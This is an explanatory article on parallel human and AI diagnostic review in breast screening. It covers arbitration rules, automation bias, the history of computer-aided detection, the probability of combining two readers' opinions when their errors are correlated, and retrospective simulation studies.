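# Parallel human and AI review in medicine: independent reading, arbitration of disagreement, and accountability

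## What parallel review and arbitration are

In parallel review, a clinician and an artificial intelligence (AI) system each judge the same diagnostic case without seeing the other's judgement, and the hospital or screening service then compares the two. If they agree, the shared answer normally stands. If they differ, the case is called discordant and goes to arbitration, a set procedure in which another clinician, a pair or a panel makes the final decision. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, because European programmes already had two people reading each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a way of settling their disagreements, long before software could replace one of them.

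### One mammogram, two readers

Suppose a woman of 58 attends the NHS Breast Screening Programme, which invites women between 50 and 70 every three years. A radiographer takes four images, two of each breast. The first reader, a radiologist or another clinician trained in mammography, records in the programme's computer system whether she should return to routine screening or be recalled for further tests. This reader notices a small cluster of calcium specks and chooses recall. A second reader examines the same images and judges the specks harmless. The case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a few colleagues together look at the images again and decide. If they choose recall, the woman goes to an assessment clinic for more imaging and possibly a biopsy. If they don't, she gets a normal result and is invited again three years later.

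Under the March 2024 guidance for image reading, *Breast screening*, every mammogram in the English programme must have two readers, but each service decides which cases to arbitrate. Two rules are common. One sends only cases on which the readers disagree to arbitration. The other sends every case that either reader recalls, including those both recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) sampled 25,000 women from each of two London centres, one using each rule. With two human readers, 3.9% of women needed arbitration at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and 11.3% at the centre that arbitrated every recall.

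The rule also seems to change how people read. If a recall by either reader counts as a recall, the two readers at the discordant-only centre cleared 93.6% of the women without cancer, and those at the other centre cleared only 88.8%. After arbitration, the figures were 96.4% and 96.6%. Readers are probably more willing to flag women when they know that colleagues will review every recall. The guidance strongly advises services with too many recalls to arbitrate every recall until their rates fall.

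*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a trial that included 46 English centres. In 13 of them a third reader arbitrated, and in the other 33 a group of two or more did. The guidance requires a reader who arbitrates alone to be of consultant level and to read at least 5,000 cases a year. Arbitrators see only the cases that at least one reader has flagged, so they can spare a healthy woman an unnecessary recall but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

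Outside screening, use of the arrangement varies more between departments. RAD Magazine's *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* notes that UK guidance does not require two readers for women who come to a clinic with symptoms. A unit in Bath arbitrated every recall for 18 months. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues (2022), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, reported that 2,673 mammograms led to 395 patients being discussed. Of these patients, 183 went home or back to routine screening and 212 were recalled, 51 of whom had cancer. The amount of work that arbitration creates depends a good deal on who the readers are. In Dundee, Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (2024), in the abstracts of the society's next meeting, found disagreements on 0.7% of mammograms when the team was experienced and 2.5% when it was less experienced.

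### Why the two judgements should be independent

Clinics more commonly show clinicians the AI's output from the start, and the clinicians accept, reject or edit it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, says this changes the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, and warns that people are not reliably good reviewers. When a system is rarely wrong, reviewers pay less attention and miss the few errors it makes. Seeing a plausible diagnosis also makes it harder to think of others. Clinicians in a hurry are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

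Parallel review is meant to avoid this by recording the human's judgement before the AI's can influence it. The reasoning predates AI. A second opinion is useful because it might differ from the first, but if the second reader already knows the first answer, their agreement may be mostly repetition. In 1967 the radiologist Smith coined the term "alliterative error" for the habit of repeating a colleague's mistake.

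Cooper and colleagues could measure how the first reader's opinion influences the second, because English services may hide that opinion but don't have to. Among 1,119,191 women, the second reader worked blind for only 34.2%. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if blind to that decision and 74.7% if not. When the first reader had not recalled her, blinding made no difference (2.33% against 2.32%). The first reader's opinion therefore influenced the second only towards recall. Copied recalls are particularly harmful under the discordant-only rule, because they remove the disagreement that would have sent the case to arbitration, and the woman goes straight to further tests.

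These data are observational. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, 5.09% against 5.35%, even though they had no earlier decision to copy. Some of the gap must therefore come from differences between centres, or from first readers behaving differently when a colleague will see their answer. The statistical model allowed for clustering by centre and reader, which reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Blinding can also fail in practice. The guidance acknowledges that paperwork can reveal the first opinion, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK systems let second readers unblind themselves.

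Having two readers work separately does not make their mistakes independent. A faint tumour may be hard for both the human and the AI to detect, and if both miss it (a parallel error), there is no disagreement to send to arbitration.

### The designs

AI can enter this process at several points. In Warren and colleagues' study, it replaced the second reader. The two arbitrators saw the boxes the AI had drawn on the images and the first reader's decision on the paperwork, so they knew which opinion was the AI's. They did not see the AI's numerical scores.

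de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested AI as an additional reader in Aberdeen, in a study named GEMINI. Two humans read and arbitrated as usual, and the service released the AI's opinion only when the AI recommended recall and the humans had not. They also describe MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which the AI's risk score determined whether one or two people read the images. GEMINI simulated a cousin of that design: the second human drops out whenever the first reader and the AI agree on no recall.

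In the two remaining designs, the AI assists a single reader. The reader either looks at the image unaided and then turns on the AI's marks, or sees the image and marks together from the start, which regulators call concurrent reading. For example, a dental product that finds signs of disease around the roots of teeth is used for concurrent reading. Its US clearance, in the copy hosted by Innolitics, describes it as an aid and not a replacement for the dentist's own complete review.

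| Design | Who sees what, and when | What triggers arbitration | Who arbitrates | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | One human reads; the AI scores the same images separately; arbitrators see both results | Human and AI differ or, under the wider rule, either recommends recall | A third reader, a pair or a panel | The arbitrators; without arbitration, the answer that human and AI share stands |
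| AI as additional reader | Two humans read and settle differences without the AI's result, which appears only if the AI would recall a woman they would not | AI recommends recall after the humans have decided against it | Two or three human readers in GEMINI | Those readers; otherwise the ordinary human decision stands |
| AI decides how many humans read | The AI scores the images first; one or two humans then read, depending on the score; designs differ on whether they see it | The service's usual rule, where two humans read | The usual third reader or panel | The single reader, or the two readers and any arbitrators |
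| Human first, then AI | One human reads and records findings, then sees the AI's marks and looks again | Normally nothing | Normally nobody | The same reader |
| Both at once | One human sees the images and the AI's marks together | Normally nothing | Normally nobody | The reader |

Only AI as second reader and AI as additional reader are parallel review in the strict sense. With AI as second reader, a woman whom the human and the AI both clear gets no further review, so only one person has looked at her images. With AI as additional reader, two people always look and the AI can only add a third look, so the design is cautious but saves no reading time by itself.

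### The measures

The counts underlying Cooper and colleagues' study are enough to define the measures researchers use to compare these designs. The table covers the 382,490 women whose second reader was blind to the first reader's opinion. Cancer here means any cancer found by screening or within the next three years.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalled | 3,399 | 11,750 | 15,149 |
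| Not recalled | 724 | 366,617 | 367,341 |
| Total | 4,123 | 378,367 | 382,490 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the service recalled, which was 82.4% (3,399 of 4,123). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared, which was 96.9% (366,617 of 378,367). The recall rate was about 4.0% (15,149 of 382,490). Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, roughly 11 in 1,000 here, so even with a specificity of 97%, the service recalled more than three women without cancer for each woman with it. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 22.4%.

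The cancer detection rate counts only cancers that screening found, per 1,000 women. Screening found 3,355, a rate of 8.8. The other 44 women with cancer whom the service recalled had tests that found nothing and were diagnosed later. These 44 and the 724 women with cancer whom the service never recalled had interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. A service learns of these only by waiting, so a study can report its detection rate years before its sensitivity.

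Every result in the table depends on the reference standard, the evidence researchers use to score a judgement right or wrong. For women who were recalled, this is usually a biopsy; for those who were not, it is the absence of a later diagnosis. Cooper and colleagues had to count women without follow-up data as healthy. A stricter standard can change the results substantially. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screening round, to see whether the AI could spot them early. By that standard, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48.0%. Without the next-round cancers, the sensitivity calculated from their counts is about 68%. Sensitivities from different studies can therefore be compared only after checking what each study counted as a cancer.

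An AI system also has an operating point, the score above which it flags a case. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women, and each extra flag may require another arbitration. The system in GEMINI came with four settings, ranging from the most specific to the most sensitive. At the second most specific setting, it recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 4.5% recalled by the human readers' routine process. In Warren and colleagues' study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to choose that centre's threshold. Choosing the operating point is partly a staffing decision, because it helps determine how many disagreements the human readers must settle.

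### From double reading to computer-aided detection

In double reading, two readers interpret the same image. This has been standard in Scottish breast screening since 1990, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*. By 2008 it was normal practice in at least 12 European countries, according to ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play*. Because double reading comes in several versions, *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2020) sorts the evidence by version.

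In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), Coolen, Voogd and colleagues used Dutch data on 99,013 women to measure the effect of a second reader without arbitration. Adding a second reader who did not know the first reader's result raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000, with 82 more cancers found and 530 more false alarms. Arbitration is meant to reduce the false alarms without missing too many of the extra cancers.

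American breast screening mostly relied on a single reader, and software first came into routine use there. In June 1998 the US device regulator, the FDA, approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The approval specified that the radiologist would first read the films in the ordinary way, then switch on the marks and go back to those areas. The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers found at screening, another 20 went undetected until later. In about half of those 20, the reader had overlooked visible signs. In the other half, the signs looked benign. Marks can help a reader notice overlooked signs, but they do much less to persuade a reader that a benign-looking spot is cancer.

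Early results looked good. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, after one practice introduced computer-aided detection (CAD), it found 19.5% more cancers and its recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, though radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was paying for CAD by 2002, and by 2008 CAD was used on 74% of American mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

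In 2007, a large study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) in that period. With CAD, 32% more women were recalled and 20% more had a biopsy, with no clear gain in early detection, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). NEJM Clinician reported that specificity at the adopting sites fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Sensitivity rose, but Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* noted that the increase was not statistically significant. According to NIH, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer the software marked. The study was limited by its use of digitised film and its assumption that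 every mammogram at a site went through the software after adoption.

CADET II, a British trial that Fiona Gilbert and colleagues published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), had results much more favourable to CAD. It randomised 31,057 women at three English centres, most of them to have their films read both by two readers and by a single reader with CAD. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with a single reader and CAD, a small but statistically significant difference.

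The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Fenton compared readers with CAD to readers without it. CADET II compared one reader plus CAD with two readers, and had no group with a single unaided reader, so it cannot show how much the software contributed. The two methods in CADET II found nearly the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. The 227 cancers were all those that screening detected, as NEJM Clinician reported, so both methods must have found 170 of them, double reading alone 29, and the single reader with CAD alone 28. Any cancer that both methods missed is absent from the 227, which overstates the sensitivity of both.

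A smaller British study of older films shows more clearly why the marks disappointed. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, had readers record their own findings before looking at the marks, as the approved procedure required. CAD put at least one mark on 64% of the normal cases and 65% of the cancer cases, which included cancers diagnosed years later, so the presence of a mark barely helped to tell the two groups apart. Readers recalled 7% of normal cases with a mark and 2% of those without, surely in part because software and people find the same tissue suspicious. They also dismissed 22 of the 119 cancers that CAD had marked in the right place. In an Italian test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, all 19 radiologists recalled more cases with the marks.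 Overall, they caught more cancers (42.1% of readings against 32.2%) and raised more false alarms (23.9% against 16.9%), much as if they had lowered their threshold for recall.

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that by 2016 more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography still used computer-aided detection (CAD), although several studies had found no gain in accuracy. Almost every CAD mark was false, and a single reader could dismiss a true one without anyone else knowing. Under parallel review, when the first reader disagrees with an AI recommendation to recall a patient, other people review the case. The newer systems also make far fewer marks. Warren and colleagues counted 0.12 false marks per case among women without cancer, and 93% of those women's images had no marks. An earlier British study of CAD had found 1.59 false marks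 per case.

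## The mathematics of two readers, a tie-break and shared errors

After a human and an AI have each judged a case, a service needs a rule for combining their opinions into one decision. It can flag the patient if either of them does, flag only if both do, or accept their answer when they agree and ask a second human when they don't. Elementary probability shows the advantages and disadvantages of each rule, and why these depend so much on whether the human and the AI make the same mistakes.

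### Three rules for combining two opinions

Suppose a service screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The human reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the AI has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. Any second human reader has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first. Suppose, for now, that all the readers' errors are independent. Among people with the disease, the AI is then as likely to miss a case the human missed as one the human caught, and the same is true of false alarms among healthy people.

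If one flag is enough for a positive result, someone with the disease goes undetected only when both readers miss it, which happens 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time. But both readers clear a healthy person only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time, so 14.5% of healthy people get a false alarm. If both readers must flag, sensitivity drops to 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, but only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of healthy people get a false alarm.

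| Rule | People with the disease flagged (of 100) | Healthy people flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human alone | 80 | 495 |
| AI alone | 85 | 990 |
| Flag if either flags | 97 | 1,436 |
| Flag only if both flag | 68 | 50 |
| Accept agreement; a second human settles disagreement | 91 | 119 |

The tie-break keeps most of the either-flags rule's extra detection and produces about a twelfth as many false alarms. It requires the second human to read 1,415 cases, 1,386 of them from healthy people.

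The two simpler rules have a history in economics. In the 1980s Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared hierarchies, their term for organisations in which everyone must approve a proposal, with polyarchies, in which one approval is enough. Hierarchies reject more good proposals and polyarchies accept more bad ones, so the better structure depends on which error does more harm. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, apply the comparison to two doctors judging a tumour. The rule is a hierarchy if both doctors must call the tumour malignant, and a polyarchy if one is enough. Their proposal, the hybrid confirmation tree, is the tie-break rule in the last row of the table.

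A service can move the tree towards a polyarchy or a hierarchy by changing the AI's threshold. If the AI flags everyone, a flag from either human is enough, so the tree becomes a polyarchy of the two humans. It becomes a hierarchy if the AI flags no one, because both humans then have to flag the patient. Thresholds in between give different balances of missed disease and false alarms, a choice that a vote among humans doesn't offer.

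The tree follows the screening rule that sends only discordant cases to arbitration. Under the wider rule, which also arbitrates cases that both readers recall, an arbitrator can dismiss a cancer that both readers found. If arbitrators read independently and were no better than the first human, the service in the example would detect 78 of the 100 cancers, fewer than a single human would, with 72 false alarms. Real arbitrators usually know why a case has reached them, which should make them less likely to dismiss it.

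### The accuracy and cost of the tie-break

Let *h* be the chance that a human is right about a case and *m* the chance that the AI is. The same algebra works for sensitivity, if the cases are all people with the disease, and for specificity, if they are all healthy. The tree can reach a correct answer in three ways:

- The human and the AI are both right, with probability hm.
- The human is right, the AI is wrong and the second human is right, with probability h · (1 − m) · h.
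- The human is wrong, the AI is right and the second human is right, with probability (1 − h) · m · h.

Adding these up gives

accuracy = hm + h·h(1 − m) + hm(1 − h).

The first human reads every case and the second reads only the disagreements, so

expected human readings per case = 1 + h(1 − m) + m(1 − h).

With *h* = 0.80 and *m* = 0.85, accuracy is 0.68 + 0.096 + 0.136 = 0.912, or 91.2%. The human and the AI disagree on 0.12 + 0.17 = 29% of cases, so the average case needs 1.29 human readings.

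The natural comparison is a vote among three humans, in which the third reads only when the first two differ. Its accuracy is h² + 2h²(1 − h), which is 89.6% here, and it needs 2.32 readings per case. The tree is 1.6 percentage points more accurate and needs 44% less human work. Subtracting the vote's accuracy from the tree's gives 2h(1 − h)(m − h). If errors are independent, the tree is therefore more accurate than the vote when the AI is more accurate than one human, and less accurate when the AI is less accurate. When the AI and the human are equally accurate, so are the tree and the vote, but the tree saves exactly one human reading per case.

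The tree can also be seen as a majority vote between two humans and one AI, in which the AI is overruled only when both humans disagree with it. In the example, the humans correctly overrule the AI in 96 of every 1,000 cases and wrongly overrule it in 34. The net gain of 62 correct cases raises accuracy from 85.0% for the AI alone to 91.2%.

### When both are wrong together

All of this assumed independent errors. In general, the chance that the human and the AI are both wrong is

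(1 − h)(1 − m) + c,

where *c* is the covariance of their errors, a measure of how much more often they err together than chance would produce. If *r* is the correlation between the errors, c = r√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m)). With a correlation of 0.3, *c* is 0.043 in the worked example, and the chance that both are wrong rises from 3.0% to about 7.3%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 cases, still assuming that the second human's errors are independent of both.

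| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human and AI both right | 680 | 723 |
| They disagree, and the second human is right | 232 | 163 |
| They disagree, and the second human is wrong | 58 | 41 |
| Human and AI both wrong | 30 | 73 |

These figures treat each case as having only two possible answers, so two readers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. This is called a parallel error, and it never goes to arbitration because the readers agree. When the readers share errors, accuracy falls from 91.2% to 88.6%, and parallel errors rise from about a third of all mistakes to almost two-thirds. Even an arbitrator who was never wrong could raise accuracy only to 92.7%, compared with 97.0% if errors were independent.

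Correlated errors also make the service look better to anyone who tracks only the disagreement rate. Disagreements fall from 29% of cases to 20%, so the second human has less to do, but more patients get the wrong answer. In the most extreme version of the example, the first human makes every mistake the AI makes, plus a few more. Disagreements then fall to 5% and accuracy to 84%, one percentage point below the AI alone.

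The human's and the AI's errors can be correlated even if neither copies the other. Suppose one case in five is hard. On the hard cases the human is right 40% of the time and the AI 45%, and on the others they are right 90% and 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group. Their overall accuracies are 80% and 85%, but they are both wrong on 7.0% of all cases, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, because both are less accurate on the same cases.

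The second human will also find the hard cases difficult. These are a fifth of all cases but nearly half of the disagreements, so someone who is right about 80% of all cases is right about only 67% of those that reach arbitration. This lowers the tree's accuracy to 86.0%. The figure of 88.6% is optimistic because it assumes that the second human does as well on disputed cases as on ordinary ones.

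To study this more generally, Berger and colleagues use a model in which the first human is a leader. The AI and the second human each repeat the leader's answer with some probability and otherwise judge for themselves. The copying is only a mathematical device for producing a chosen amount of agreement. Putting the worked example through their equations gives these accuracies:

| Human–AI correlation | Human–human correlation | Hybrid confirmation tree | Vote of three humans |
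|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 87.8% | 84.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 86.0% | 84.7% |

Correlated errors among humans reduce the vote's accuracy more than the tree's, because the vote uses three people who might share a mistake and the tree uses only two. If humans make very similar errors and the AI's errors are different enough, the tree can be more accurate than the vote even when the AI is somewhat less accurate than a human. The vote is more accurate in the second row, where the AI shares the first human's errors and other humans don't. Berger and colleagues consider this highly unlikely.

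### Results on real judgements

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on faked videos and one on whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. Each dataset contained many people's separate answers to the same questions, so they could combine the answers of two people with the AI's and work out what decision the tree would have produced.

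Each skin cancer dataset had 100 photographs of skin lesions, 20 of which were melanomas according to laboratory examination of the tissue. In one set, the photographs came from a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 157 dermatologists had judged them. In the other, they came from ordinary cameras, and 145 had judged them. Berger and colleagues trained an image classifier on more than 58,000 other photographs and checked that none of the test images was among them.

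The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote of three dermatologists on the dermoscopic images (95% interval 7.9 to 12.9) and 8.5 points more accurate on the ordinary photographs. Across all six datasets, the gain ranged from 2.3 points (rearrest) to 10.4, and the tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote. It was also more accurate than votes of 15 people.

These gains call for some caution. Berger and colleagues chose the AI threshold that gave the tree its highest accuracy on each dataset, although the advantage remained about the same when they chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others. Accuracy is also a poor measure when only 20 lesions in 100 are melanomas, since calling every lesion benign would be 80% accurate. However, each dataset had at least one threshold at which the tree both detected more true cases and raised fewer false alarms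 than the vote. Another limitation is that the dermatologists had only a photograph, whereas in a clinic they can examine the patient.

In five of the six datasets, people agreed more with each other than with the AI, after correcting for chance agreement. The median gap in Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 for faked videos to 0.70 for one of the forecasting sets. In the rearrest dataset, people agreed more with the AI, by 0.03, and the tree also gained least there. The skin cancer classifier seems to have contributed something that another dermatologist would not have.

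The assumption that the second human is independent is less well supported. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions to examine how a second human settles disagreements between the AI and the first human, again by pairing people who had answered without help. When the AI was right and the first human wrong, the second human sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first human right, the second human rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. If the second human were independent of both, the two percentages would be about the same.

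The leader model predicts the opposite pattern, since it makes the second human most reliable when the first is right. The hard-case example matches the direction of the pattern. In that example, the second human is right 69% of the time when the AI is right and 63% when it is wrong, because the AI's errors are concentrated on cases that people also find hard. The gap in the real data is much larger. The averages include tasks on which people were right barely more than half the time, so they are not estimates for a clinic, but the same tendency appeared in every dataset.

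*Beyond AI advice* mainly compared the tree with the more common arrangement in which one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 points overall. People who saw the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was correct and contradicted them, though they also resisted incorrect advice 80% of the time. In the four medical datasets, the tree's advantage was 3.3 and 4.7 points for dermatologists judging skin lesions, 2.2 points for experts judging growths in colonoscopy videos and 1.1 points for less experienced colleagues. The 4.7-point estimate comes from only 24 images, and its interval includes zero, as does the interval for the less experienced group. The tree needed a second human for 33% and 35% of the skin lesions and for 20% and 25% of the colonoscopy cases. None of these tie-breakers had seen the AI's opinion,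 whereas arbitrators in a real service often see it.

### Correlation under the other two rules

For the tree, correlated errors lower both sensitivity and specificity. With an independent second human, the loss in either is c(2h − 1). Under the simpler rule that both readers must flag a patient, the chance that they do is the product of their separate chances plus the covariance, so correlation increases both detection among people with the disease and false alarms among healthy people. If one reader's flag is enough, correlation reduces both, because two readers who tend to flag the same people flag fewer people between them.

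*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for readers who give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. An AI rules a case out if its negative result is final, so that the service flags a patient only when both readers do. It rules a case in if its positive result alone is enough to flag the patient. The paper fixes the AI's threshold, varies the radiologist's, and plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate to give the ROC curve. A larger area under this curve means better discrimination. When the AI rules cases out, the area grows as the two readers' scores become more correlated among diseased patients and less correlated among healthy ones. When it rules cases in, the opposite holds.

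They then measured the correlations in three sets of mammograms. In a Dutch set, 12 radiologists had scored images from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a radiologist of middling performance, the correlation with the AI's scores was 0.29 among healthy women and 0.45 among women with cancer. The corresponding correlations were 0.09 and 0.40 in an American set, and 0.07 and 0.67 in a Swedish one. In all three sets, a model that used the measured correlations fitted the results better than one that assumed independence. These are correlations between scores, or between AI scores and coarse human ratings, so they can't simply replace the 0.3 in the worked example, which is a correlation between errors.

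The AI's and the radiologist's results were highly correlated in the Swedish set, which included 873 women with cancer and 7,850 without. Mastrianni and colleagues supposed that the AI would rule out half of the healthy women before anyone looked at their images. In four groups of women with different breast density, the radiologist's specificity rose by 4 to 7 percentage points and sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 points. The AI discarded almost no cancers that the radiologist would have caught. Ruling cases out appears to do so little harm here partly because the radiologist tends to miss the same cancers as the AI, and discarding those doesn't lower the radiologist's sensitivity.

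In the American set, where the correlation among cancers was lower and the AI was weaker than the radiologists, the same step raised specificity from 77% to 88% but cut sensitivity from 76% to 70%. Both calculations assume that radiologists would keep the same threshold after the AI had removed the easy cases, which Mastrianni and colleagues call unlikely.

### What if the AI is better alone?

Now suppose that the AI is right 95% of the time and the humans are still right 80% of the time. The tree's accuracy is then 94.4%, so the service would make fewer mistakes if it used the AI alone.

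The humans still help in some cases. In every 1,000, they correctly overrule the AI 32 times, but they wrongly overrule it 38 times. In general, with independent errors, the tree beats the AI only if

m < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

The right-hand side is the chance that two humans who independently give the same answer are correct. This chance is 84.5% if each human is right 70% of the time, 94.1% if each is right 80% of the time, and 98.8% if each is right 90% of the time. The tree is therefore better than both the AI and a vote of three humans only when the AI's accuracy lies between that of one human and this limit. Shared errors usually narrow this range, and can eliminate it if they are strong enough. In the hard-case example, the tree is only one percentage point more accurate than the AI.

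The evidence mostly supports the objector. In all six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people. The study does not support the earlier finding in *Confirmation trees* (Andersen, Analytis and colleagues, 2023) that the method outperformed both experts and the algorithm at diagnosing skin lesions. In the Dutch mammograms, every combination that Mastrianni and colleagues tried was better than the radiologist and worse than the AI. *Beyond AI advice* suggests a draw, since on average across its ten datasets, second humans settled disagreements correctly about as often as they would have by always siding with the AI.

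Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either alone. A meta-analysis of more than 100 studies found that human-AI pairs often do worse than their better member alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) accepts these limits and proposes treating complementarity as only one sign that a team's conclusions are reliable, alongside the team's past performance and the practices around it.

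One reply to the objection is that accuracy counts every error equally, while a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall. Suppose the AI has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and humans have 80% for both. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them with cancer, the AI alone makes fewer total errors than the tree, but the tree finds about 6 more cancers and produces about 59 more false alarms. Many services would accept ten false alarms for each extra cancer found.

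However, a service that wants to find more cancers can lower the AI's own threshold without paying anyone to read 10,000 cases. In the six datasets, the tree's ROC curve had the same shape as the AI's and lay below it, so weighting missed cancers and false alarms differently did not make the tree the better choice. In the Swedish mammograms, though, letting the AI rule cases out at a strict threshold gave higher sensitivity, over part of the range, than either the radiologist or the AI alone achieved at the same false-alarm rate.

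Unfamiliar cases give a stronger reason to keep the humans. The AI's 95% accuracy was measured on past cases, and a new scanner or a different population can reduce it. If it falls to 70%, so does the accuracy of a service that relies on the AI alone. The tree's accuracy falls only to 86.4%, because with humans at 80%, each point the AI loses lowers the tree's accuracy by about a third of a point. Compared with the AI alone, the tree is 0.6 points less accurate on familiar cases and 16.4 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones, so it is more accurate overall if more than about one case in 28 is unfamiliar. Disagreements would also rise from 23% to 38%, which should alert someone to the problem. All this assumes that the humans remain 80% accurate on unfamiliar cases, and they may not.

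A precaution that takes less human work is to send people only the cases the AI is unsure about, as in a study of 41,469 mammograms covered in AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. But that depends on the AI being unsure about the cases it would get wrong.

The objection also depends on the AI being better than whatever it would replace, which in breast screening is often a system of several readers and arbitrators. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, which uses Australian data, reports that AI readers compare well with individual radiologists but cannot match programmes with several readers.

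The remaining reply is about responsibility rather than accuracy. Under the tree, at least one human has always endorsed the final decision, and a human can answer for it in a way that software can't. With the 95% accurate AI, however, requiring that endorsement leads to six extra errors in every 1,000 cases. The endorsement is also worth least when the human and the AI make the same mistake, because one person has approved the wrong answer and nobody has had a reason to look again.

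## Studies of archived cases: how human and AI errors overlap

The easiest way to measure how often a human and an AI make the same mistake is to look at old cases. A screening service keeps the images, each reader's opinion and the final decision, and after a few years its records also show who turned out to have cancer. Researchers can run an AI system on the old images, substitute its opinion for one reader's, and work out what would have happened. Such a study puts no patient at risk and can include hundreds of thousands of women.

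### Filling in the missing arbitrations

Researchers can reuse the original arbitrator's decision when the AI and the remaining human disagree about a case on which the two original readers also disagreed. But the AI also creates new disagreements, mostly by flagging women whom both readers cleared. Nobody arbitrated those cases at the time, so researchers have to assume a result.

In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) used the second reader's original opinion to settle new disagreements between the AI and the first reader. In these cases the two readers had always agreed, so the AI was always overruled. This underrates the AI on women with cancer, since it could get no credit for a tumour that both readers had missed, and overrates it on healthy women, since every false alarm about a woman whom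 both readers had cleared was dismissed. The finding that the AI did not increase recalls was therefore largely a result of the method.

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, analysed 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark and simulated an arbitrator who was right as often as the real ones. But the real arbitrators had mostly judged cases that one reader already found suspicious. A cancer that two readers overlooked is probably harder to recognise, so this assumption is likely to make the AI look better than it is.

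The way a study simulates arbitration has a large effect on how many women with interval cancers are recalled. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the AI flagged 111 of 373 interval cancers, but the simulated service recalled only 27 of those 111 women. In the Danish study, at the more sensitive of two settings, the AI flagged 139 of 562 interval cancers, and the simulated service recalled 130 women with interval cancers. That count includes any women flagged only by the human reader. The two AI systems flagged similar shares of the cancers, so most of the difference must come from the simulated arbitrators.

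Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, counted the cancers that would have gone to arbitration or straight to an assessment clinic, without simulating the arbitrators' decisions. This in effect assumes that arbitrators never dismiss a cancer, and it favours whichever pair of readers flags more women.

The choice of threshold can also make the AI look more accurate than it would be in practice. Elhakim and colleagues chose theirs by matching the first reader's accuracy on the same mammograms they then used for the test, which a real service can't do in advance. Most studies also count the AI as correct if it flagged a woman with cancer, even if it marked the wrong place. When Kelly and colleagues checked the interval cancers that their AI had flagged, it had marked the correct breast in 88% of cases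 but the cancer itself in only 58%. An arbitrator who looks at the wrong spot and finds nothing might well dismiss the case.

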